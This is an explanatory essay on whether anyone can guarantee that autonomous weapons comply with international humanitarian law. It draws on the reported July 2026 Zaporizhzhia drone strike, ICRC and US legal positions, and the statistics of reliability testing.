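# Who could guarantee that an autonomous weapon stays within international law

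## Autonomous weapons and what guaranteeing their conduct would mean

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and strikes targets without further human action. People design it and decide to use it, but nobody picks the particular truck, radar or person it hits. Armed forces have used simple autonomous weapons for decades, mostly mines and the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. In the mid-2020s, cheap cameras and small computers began to let attack drones work the same way, including over cities.

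International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, limits the use of force in armed conflict. It imposes obligations on states, other parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", as the *Rolling text* (2025) states in a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). So any guarantee that an autonomous weapon will stay within the law has to come from a person or an institution. They have to give it in advance, about strikes that nobody will be directing when they happen.

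The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years to develop an instrument on these weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

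Most governments and scholars define autonomous weapons broadly. The US Department of Defense includes any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means to apply force. A weapon still qualifies if an operator watches it and can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this broad definition the "standard view" and count the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to protect the victims of war, among its adherents. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a purely mechanical device can meet it.

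Narrower definitions exist, and they matter here because they make a guarantee very cheap. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction. The same document then stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood object that the definition seems to serve a political aim, and it is hard to disagree: a government that defines the class so as to leave it empty can promise anything at all about its members. (A 2022 document softened the wording.)

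On 4 September 2026, the CCW's parties agreed in the expert group on the basic elements for defining these weapons, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Their description follows the American wording closely but adds that the weapon can strike in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this addition narrows the definition very little, since even a system that only shoots down missiles can kill people with falling debris. Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon is not excluded from the category just because a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

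### From activation to strike

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars and sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Before launch, the crew loads a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon will treat as a target, which in this case is the radio emissions typical of a certain type of radar. The crew also sets where the munition may fly and for how long. The last human act is activation, after which the weapon can select and strike targets on its own. The munition flies its search pattern, and when it picks up an emission, its software compares the signal with the profile. If they match closely enough, the munition turns towards the source and dives. This might happen after four minutes, after two hours or not at all.

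Other weapons follow the same steps with different sensors. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals as possible triggers. The ICRC argues that in every case users do not choose, and probably will not know, which specific person or object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

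A target profile describes sensor readings, while the law concerns what an object is for and what a person is doing. This mismatch produces false matches, which are objects or people that fit the profile although the law protects them from attack, such as a civilian radar with emissions similar to a military one's. The ICRC's paper breaks a weapon's performance into several parts. The profile has to describe lawful targets, the sensor has to read the surroundings accurately, the software and the fuse have to respond correctly to the reading, and the strike has to land where it should. A failure in any one of these can kill the wrong people, even if the others work well.

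### Weapons that already work this way

The mine is the crudest example. Its target profile may be no more than a certain weight or a touch, so a soldier or a farmer can set it off. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns on warships, react to incoming missiles, and active protection systems similarly protect armoured vehicles. Missiles that home on radar emissions have also existed for decades, and Lundgren and Wood count them as autonomous weapons under the standard view.

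Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly kept these weapons under tight limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the systems are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can step in. That record is reassuring about ship guns, but much of the reassurance comes from their surroundings, since very little at sea looks like an incoming missile.

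Camera-guided drones operate outside those surroundings. Russia has used one called the V2U in combat since February 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found no parts that would let an operator control them, but enough computing power to run software that perceives and selects targets. Ukraine has its own camera-guided drone, the Hornet. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says it can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle without any connection to its pilot, in a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Militaries want this, he says, because a drone that does not depend on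 a radio signal is much harder to jam.

The pilot of an ordinary remotely piloted drone watches the video, picks the target and steers or confirms the attack. Many such drones now have software that locks on to the target for the last stretch of the flight, when jamming is worst. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can lock on, since a person has already chosen what to hit. Its definition also excludes decision-support software, which may sort intelligence or propose targets but leaves a person to order the strike. These differences can be hard to see from outside. For example, a drone that locks on to a chosen target and one that selects its own both need a camera and a computer.

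### The rules, and the people they bind

Much of the law on attacks is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that not every state has joined. Many of its rules also bind states as customary law. The main rules are short but hard to apply to a weapon that selects its own targets.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
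- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive beside the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
- Indiscriminate weapons: nobody may use a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
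- Legal review: under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state must examine whether a new weapon could be used lawfully.

Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature, while others, such as bridges and fuel depots, are civilian objects that become military objectives only through how people use them.

Several parties can affect whether a strike follows these rules. The state buys and deploys the weapon and is bound by the treaties. A manufacturer designs it and may train the software that recognises targets. Component suppliers sell the chips and cameras, sometimes without knowing what the buyer is building. A commander decides where and when to use the weapon, and an operator prepares and activates it. An outside inspector could in principle vouch for it as well. Any of them might make promises about the weapon's conduct, and a strike in the summer of 2026 gives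 some idea of what those promises would have to cover.

### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia is a large city in south-eastern Ukraine, close to the front. On Monday 6 July 2026, UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) quoted the head of the regional administration as saying that Russian forces had been attacking the city's petrol stations since the morning. That evening a drone came down at another station. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) gave the first official count as two dead and nine wounded, including a boy of eight. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

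At first this seemed to be an ordinary drone attack. Seven weeks later, on 24 August, the New York Times reported that the drone, a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing model called the Molniya, had selected its final target by itself. According to that report, as retold in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, human operators launched the drone towards the petrol station and left the exact aim point to onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

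The newspaper relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out their reasons in most detail. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found a Jetson Orin inside drones of this type, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so they could see the stored pictures of the terrain that helped the drone stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. These included petrol stations, according to the Ukrainian news site Censor.net in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно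 обирають ціль* ("Russian drones with AI choose their own target").

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins, but the photographs show two other drones that Ukrainian officials had recovered. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio, but they would also fit a drone that flies to fixed coordinates. The list of target classes makes autonomous selection the better explanation, since a drone bound for fixed coordinates would not need one. Evidence from before the strike also supports this explanation. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* described a recovered Molniya with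 only a camera and a computer and no visible control antenna, and Meduza notes that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July. It remains uncertain whether this drone had already selected a tank as its target when it hit the wall.

The Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Two months after the strike, a Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that IHL applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that human control is important for ensuring compliance. The delegate added that each state should decide for itself what form that control takes. The remarks are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

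On the definition used here, the Molniya could still count as autonomous even if people had chosen the petrol station and the software chose only where to hit it. If the Ukrainian account is right, no person picked the object that the drone was to strike, and nobody could have changed the choice after launch. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". The ICRC would dispute that description, because in its view the decision to launch the weapon, and so to carry out the attack, always belongs to a human being, whatever the software does afterwards.

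An autonomous drone had killed people before this. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS made a narrower claim about Zaporizhzhia, calling it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

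The reported failure that killed these three people was in how the drone flew, while public argument about autonomous weapons tends to focus on whether the software can tell a tank from a bus. If the manufacturer had truthfully promised that the software would never mistake anything else for a propane tank, the promise would have held on 6 July and the same three people would have died. A guarantee that protected them would have had to cover the route over the apartment buildings, the drone's ability to climb, and what the warhead does when the drone hits something else first.

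Better flying would not have made the attack lawful either. A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object, which the law protects. Unless this one was serving a military purpose, its propane tanks were themselves false matches, and software that identified them perfectly would still have guided the drone to a protected target.

### Foresight, control and answerability

"Guarantee" can mean different things. A washing machine's guarantee is a promise that somebody will repair the machine or pay if it breaks, not that it will never break. People who ask for a guarantee about a weapon usually want more than repair or payment, so it helps to separate three things that a guarantor might offer.

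Foresight means knowing beforehand what the weapon will do. The ICRC says commanders must be able to judge in advance whether each strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and the whole time in which it is active. Test results can provide some of this knowledge, provided that combat conditions resemble the test conditions. An enemy has every reason to make them differ. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

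Control means being able to keep the weapon within limits, even when it does something nobody predicted. A supervisor with a working off-switch has control, and a crew that can restrict the weapon to a small area and a short time before launch has it to a lesser degree. The draft by the GGE on LAWS lists such measures, including limits on the types of target, the duration and the number of strikes, and some means of deactivating the weapon in time. Methods that depend on sending the weapon a message after launch don't work on a drone with no antenna.

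Answerability means paying compensation or facing punishment if the weapon violates international law. It requires no knowledge of the weapon or power over it, so a rich state could promise to compensate every victim of a system it neither understands nor can stop. The money would help the victims' families, but the promise would make people safer only to the extent that the prospect of paying made the state more careful.

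In other cases, too, a party may have only some of the three. Someone who lays a mine knows what it will do when something heavy enough passes over it, but cannot stop it. The supervisor of an opaque system may be able to shut it down without knowing what it was about to do. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the launch crew presumably knew where they were sending the drone but could not recall it by radio after launch. Nvidia says that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia and cannot track its products after sale. If so, it has neither foresight nor control. Russia could investigate, pay compensation and punish those responsible, but it has not acknowledged that anything happened.

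A credible guarantee of lawful conduct would need all three, from one party or from several together. Whether anyone can give one therefore depends on which of the three the state, the manufacturer and its suppliers, the commander, the operator and any outside inspector each have.

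## What the law of war demands before a weapon is activated

Anyone who guarantees that an autonomous weapon will stay within IHL is promising that it will meet a legal standard that governments do not agree on. Most governments accept the same basic rules but disagree about how much a person must know at activation, when nobody can yet say which object or person the weapon will strike.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

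IHL prohibits indiscriminate weapons and, separately, indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. A soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a village breaks the law even though the rifle is a lawful weapon. For an autonomous weapon, the first prohibition concerns how it works in general, and the second concerns what it can be expected to do when someone activates it at a particular place and time.

According to the ICRC, a weapon escapes outright prohibition only if people can use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. The United States, in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), describes an inherently indiscriminate weapon as one "incapable of being used consistent with the principles of distinction and proportionality". Some weapons would pass one test and fail the other. For example, a munition might reliably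 find armoured vehicles in open desert but confuse them with lorries in towns, where its buyer mainly wants to use it. Read literally, the American wording would allow this munition because its desert use would be lawful, but it would fail the ICRC's test because its expected use includes towns.

They agree about the extreme case, a weapon that strikes civilian objects at random. The ICRC also objects to weapons so opaque that users cannot understand, predict or explain what they will do, since using one would amount to firing blind. It is especially wary of weapons that go on learning after activation, and of swarms, whose collective behaviour people can predict only in probabilities. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an academic defence of autonomous weapons, is more forgiving and asks only whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. Behaving probabilistically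 can't by itself disqualify a weapon, since artillery shells scatter too. But gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, so the ICRC's objection is strong when nobody has a comparable figure for the swarm.

A weapon that passes this test can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of a user who activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Activating the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it would also be unlawful. On that view, the user has broken the law even if the weapon happens to hit only troop carriers.

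### The case for judging every possible strike

The ICRC builds its main argument from these rules and from the way the weapons work.

1. The rules on attacks bind people. Additional Protocol I addresses some of them expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and these people cannot hand the legal judgement over to a machine.
2. Every strike by an autonomous weapon is an act of violence against the enemy, so every strike has to comply with the rules on attacks.
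3. The user does not choose the specific target or the moment of the strike.
4. That makes activation the last point at which a person can be sure of making the judgement.
5. The user must therefore ensure, at activation, that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active.

The crew that sends a loitering munition after enemy radars would have to ask which other radars within its reach emit similar signals, whether any of those are civilian, who might be standing next to each one, and how all this might change in two hours. They might be able to answer these questions for a few square kilometres of front line over ten minutes, but they could not for a whole province. This is why the ICRC says that users can meet the standard only under strict limits on targets, area and time.

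Users have to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, not all conceivable ones, so the standard is less absolute than "every possible strike" suggests. The same ICRC paper describes a user who is "reasonably satisfied". If an ambulance breaks down beside a radar on a road that no ambulance ever uses, the launch does not become unlawful in hindsight. Critics sometimes attack a much stronger claim. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, objected to the idea that a proportionate weapon needs a programmed response to every factual scenario of war, arguing that the law requires only lawful use given what is known at deployment. The ICRC could accept most of that argument, but it would add that a user who knows very little at deployment should not deploy the weapon.

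### When an attack begins

The argument depends on treating activation as the start of the attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves open whether the violence starts when a crew switches the weapon on or when the weapon finds a target. The ICRC treats each selection and strike as an attack that begins at activation. It cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules usually applied to attacks take effect when soldiers lay the mine, not when someone sets it off.

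The United States disagrees. It argued in a 2019 paper that the rules address attacks rather than the firing or activation of weapons, and that activation "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". This is plausible for a warship's defensive gun. The crew may leave the gun on all night without it firing, and it would be odd to call that an attack. The argument is harder to accept for a munition circling over a town. If the attack begins only when the software finds a match, the rules on attacks start to apply when there may be nobody able to apply them. Even so, the United States still expects the commander to weigh the risk to civilians before activation and to take feasible precautions.

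*Bombs, Bots* defends autonomous weapons, but it arrives at nearly the same premise the ICRC starts from. It argues that a weapon cannot attack anyone because it is not an agent and merely "executes processes" for the people who deployed it. Any breach must therefore be traced to a person's choice, so legal responsibility rests entirely on the decision to activate the weapon.

Treating activation as the start of the attack has a drawback, though. One view in the expert group's 2019 discussions was that human judgement has to be close in time to the attack (GGE on LAWS, 2019). If the attack starts at activation, the crew's judgement always meets that requirement, even when the munition then circles for six hours. The protection therefore has to come from the duty to foresee what might happen during those six hours.

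### A tank, and the excavator that resembles it

Distinction is easiest to apply to tanks. A tank is a military objective by nature, so if it is one when the crew activates the weapon, it will probably still be one when the weapon strikes. Its shape and heat also differ from those of most civilian vehicles. Applying the rule still takes some judgement, because an object counts as a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying a tank in a museum offers none.

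The difficulty arises when a civilian object matches a weapon's target profile. *Bombs, Bots* considers an anti-tank weapon that may strike some of the heavy construction vehicles in the area. Under the ICRC's reading, a user who could reasonably expect this would be launching an indiscriminate attack. The article argues that the launch might still be lawful if destroying the tanks is militarily critical, no available weapon discriminates better and the risk to civilians is not excessive. The disagreement is over whether hitting a construction vehicle counts as an attack on a civilian object or as incidental damage. IHL forbids attacks on civilian objects, however many tanks the weapon also destroys, but tolerates incidental damage within the limits of proportionality.

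To defend the second answer, the article describes an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work, for example as cleaners and secretaries. It stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in an armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms and, less reliably, weapons. The quadcopter would probably kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article argues that if the bomb is lawful, the quadcopter must be too, because a person directs either weapon at the command centre and the bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. It adds that the duty to minimise civilian harm obliges the attacker to choose the quadcopter.

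This is a good argument against allowing the bomb but forbidding the quadcopter. It is a much weaker argument for autonomous weapons in general, because in the example every likely false match is inside a building that is itself a lawful target. There is a similar condition in the American paper, which says a commander could send a weapon against an area provided the area itself is a military objective. An excavator on a building site five kilometres from the nearest tank is not inside a lawful target. It is hard to call its destruction incidental when there was nothing military there to hit.

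### A bus that carried troops an hour ago

When an object is a military objective only because of its use, the crew's information about it can be out of date before the munition arrives. Suppose the enemy has been moving soldiers in requisitioned city buses, and a crew launches a munition with a target profile for buses. At activation, a bus is carrying soldiers to the front. An hour later the soldiers have got off and the driver is back on the ordinary route. The munition's sensors would register the same bus, but it has become a civilian object again, and no military advantage could justify aiming at it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses such a bus to explain why weapons should strike only objects that are military objectives by nature.

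Suppose the soldiers are still on board, but the bus has driven from an empty road into a crowded market. It remains a lawful target, but whether anyone may strike it depends on proportionality. The expected civilian harm and the military advantage, which must be "concrete and direct", can both change during the flight. The market may fill up, or the battle the soldiers were meant to join may end, so that killing them gains less. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, which in a city could include the effects of damage to essential civilian infrastructure. A crew cannot put specific figures on any of this until it knows which bus, which street and what time of day.

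Another old dispute is over how many strikes belong in one calculation. The United States and ten other countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve one concerted operation, such as several munitions sent against the radars of a single air-defence system. Unrelated strikes each need their own justification. The 2019 American paper refers to the risk of civilian casualties from "the activation of the weapon", which suggests a single judgement covering every strike that follows.

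The difference could be large for a munition patrolling a road for two hours if a school beside the road empties during the second. One judgement covering the whole patrol might find the overall risk acceptable, while a strike in the second hour, taken alone, would be plainly excessive. The strike-by-strike approach is the safer one here, and it need not stop the operation, because the crew can simply limit the patrol to the first hour. (The American paper's own illustration is a system that shoots down incoming projectiles with rounds that destroy themselves in flight. There the two approaches would rarely give different answers.)

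### A soldier who surrenders

Additional Protocol I protects enemy soldiers who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and those who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded or unconscious. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat*, "out of the fight". The rule covers anyone whom the attacker should recognise as out of the fight, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse. Precautions matter most in this case, especially the duty to call off an attack. A rifleman can do that by lowering the rifle, but nobody can call off a weapon that has no link to an operator, so its own sensors and software would have to detect the surrender.

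The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could recognise surrender or injury. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one who is about to aim it. States also disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. An army that used such weapons in large numbers might also violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors if the weapons could not recognise surrender or injury.

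*Bombs, Bots* replies that the law asks for a clear expression of surrender, so nobody has to guess a soldier's intentions. It says that machines can reliably recognise the standard gestures and that some existing platforms already do. Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise, but the same is true for a pilot strafing a trench, and the law does not expect a pilot to see what an infantryman in the trench would see.

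That comparison leaves out the choice of weapon. The ICRC points out that using an autonomous weapon cannot in itself justify skipping precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If the attacker could have sent a drone whose pilot can see the raised hands and break off the attack, the rules on precautions may require using that drone instead. If jamming rules out the piloted drone and the only alternative is artillery, the pilot comparison becomes much stronger.

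It is even harder to judge whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. A thief who means to sell them keeps the protection of a civilian, but one who means to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. *Bombs, Bots* suggests a cautious design that treats anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian until they visibly take part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a weapon at soldiers. The article accepts that such a weapon would miss a lookout with a mobile phone. The design would work better than a profile of "armed men", but the weapon would still have to distinguish an attacker taking aim from a frightened householder doing the same, and the design would do nothing to protect the wounded.

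### The reasonable commander

These replies rest on a general view of what the law expects. In the American version, commanders must assess the available information in good faith, though that information is usually bad. They may activate a weapon that selects targets they did not know about, just as they may lay anti-tank mines in a mountain pass without a specific tank in mind. But they must intend the weapon to strike military objectives, and it must work with "sufficient reliability".

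Lawyers trace the tolerance for honest error to the Rendulic rule, which comes from the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals after the Second World War. Under the rule, courts judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. (Whether the state must still pay compensation for an honest mistake is a separate matter.) The rule fits mistakes about the enemy, who can hide things, better than mistakes about one's own weapon. An army can usually find out before a battle how its own munition reacts to excavators, so a commander who never asked would have trouble showing that the information was not reasonably available.

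Supporters add that more precise machines could make war less harmful. The American paper suggests that an autonomous system might secure an area with less danger to civilians than a minefield or artillery fire, and that using it might then count as a precaution that the law requires. Russia's delegate made a broader claim in September 2026, saying that these weapons could significantly reduce harm and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate offered no evidence, and the claim is harder to credit because Russia has not answered for the drone at Zaporizhzhia. The American claim is more careful, but it compares the autonomous system only with mines and artillery. It is an open question whether the system would also be less dangerous to civilians than a weapon under close human control, and the rules on precautions make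 that comparison relevant whenever such a weapon is available.

Tim McFarland, an academic at the University of Queensland, also finds no rule of IHL that necessarily rules out "a degree of reliance on machines". The law lecturer Elliot Winter, who quotes McFarland in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, thinks such permissive positions go against the weight of scholarly and diplomatic opinion. But McFarland's claim is hard to dispute, because even the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks in an attack, as long as a person judges whether they do so well enough.

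In many cases the two readings would give the same answer. Under either one, a weapon that targets warships far from any shipping lane would pass, and software that attacks any petrol station within range would fail unless somebody has good reason to think that each station serves the enemy's forces. The answers differ when a user expects some false matches but believes the military gain is worth them.

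### No permitted error rate

IHL sets no numerical threshold for such cases. The American paper supports relying on an automated assessment with a "very low" rate of false positives, but not on one with a "significant" rate when there is time to check. It gives no figure for either rate. The ICRC says that judgements about who and what is a lawful target "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

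There is good reason not to set a single limit on a weapon's error rate. Suppose a weapon mistakes one in every thousand civilian vehicles it scans for a tank. On a desert track where it scans ten of them per mission, it would make about one wrong match in a hundred missions. On a city ring road where it scans five thousand, it would make about five on a single mission. No commander could treat the two launches alike, and any single limit would be too loose for the ring road or needlessly strict for the desert. Lawfulness also depends on what the strike is expected to achieve and which other weapons are available, neither of which is a property of the machine.

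The law is workable without a permitted error rate for human soldiers too, but a soldier can apply a vague standard to the person in front of them, while an autonomous weapon's standard must be set beforehand. Its software usually has a setting for how closely a sensor reading must match the target profile before the weapon strikes. With a looser setting, the weapon detects more tanks but also mistakes more excavators for tanks. Engineers or commanders have to choose the setting based on vague legal terms such as "feasible" and "excessive".

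Diplomats have not made these words much more precise. On 2 September 2026 the expert group was still discussing whether weapons should be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, according to the automatic record of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair acknowledged the next day that some delegations did not regard terms in one paragraph as agreed in IHL or as having a shared interpretation. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the meeting before the text was adopted that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and that its consent did not make the text's obligations settled customary law.

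So an engineer needs a more specific requirement than "this weapon complies with IHL" to build to and test. One that would work, at least in principle, is "in daylight and clear weather, this weapon mistakes no more than one civilian lorry in a thousand for a tank". A manufacturer could promise this without knowing where the weapon will fly. To judge whether using it would comply with IHL, a commander would still need to know how many lorries use the road, what destroying the tanks would gain and whether a safer weapon was available.

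## How far testing can bound a weapon's errors

A manufacturer might promise that its munition mistakes no more than one civilian lorry in a thousand for a tank. To test this, its engineers could remove the warhead, fly the munition past 300 lorries and record whether the software would have struck any of them. A result of no strikes would not establish the promised rate, because a munition that mistakes one lorry in a hundred, ten times that rate, would pass the same test about one time in twenty.

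### What a run of clean trials proves

The calculation assumes that the munition has the same probability p of mistaking each lorry for a tank, and that the trials are independent, so a mistake in one does not change the probability of a mistake in another. The probability that the munition makes no mistake is then 1 − p for one lorry and (1 − p)^n for n lorries.

The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

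(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, engineers who see no failures in 300 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To claim 0.1%, they need 3,000 trials without a failure. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of a cluster munition, gives the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995, and shows that a single failure raises them to 473 and 4,742. So if a weapon misidentifies one lorry in the first 2,995 trials, the engineers need another 1,747 without a second mistake to claim 0.1%.

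The 95% is the chance that a munition exactly at the limit would fail the test. It is not the probability that this munition is within the limit, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. By the same reasoning, someone who knew nothing about the munition before seeing 3,000 clean trials should think it about as likely as not that the next 3,000 will include a mistake.

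### Large numbers of uses

At a failure rate of 0.1%, there would be about ten failures in 10,000 uses, and a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 uses. An army that buys cheap drones by the thousand therefore needs a much lower failure rate than one that owns fifty expensive missiles, and it needs proportionally more trials without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

A drone that scans 5,000 civilian vehicles on every flight over a ring road needs even more trials. If its buyer will accept one wrong match per hundred flights, the software can wrongly match no more than one vehicle in 500,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 1.5 million trials without an error. Engineers could make that number more feasible by running recorded video through the software instead of flying, but they would still need pictures of a very wide variety of vehicles.

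Testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for software that keeps aircraft in the air. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

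Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on less than 0.1% after programmers removed several bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each repair improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

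Nobody demands an error rate of one in a billion from a munition. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because designers trade some safety from faults for safety from the enemy. A serious test programme could support an error rate of one in a thousand. The NASA calculation is a reason to distrust anyone who cites only tests when promising that a weapon will practically never make a mistake.

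### When real targets are rare

When real targets are rare, most of a weapon's matches can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Suppose a drone searches an area where one vehicle in a thousand is a tank and the rest are civilian. Its software detects 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In scanning 100,000 vehicles, it would on average detect 99 tanks and mistake 999 civilian vehicles for tanks.

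| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All vehicles | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 matches, about 9%, are tanks. A single-use munition that dives on the first match it finds would hit a civilian vehicle about ten times out of eleven.

In a desert where half of all vehicles are tanks, the same software would correctly match 495 of every 1,000 vehicles and wrongly match 5, so 99% of its matches would be right. To reach 99% in the first area, it could mistake only one civilian vehicle in 100,000 for a tank, and its makers would need about 300,000 trials without an error to show that.

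The usual summary figure, overall accuracy, doesn't show any of this. The software in the table classifies 99% of vehicles correctly, but software that never reported a match would classify 99.9% correctly. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to a seller who advertises "99% accuracy" without saying how many tanks were in the test.

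### Unfamiliar places and angles

So far we have assumed that p is the same on the test range and in the war. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a system receives after deployment differ from the data it learned from. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists this among the reasons why good benchmark results may not carry over to actual use.

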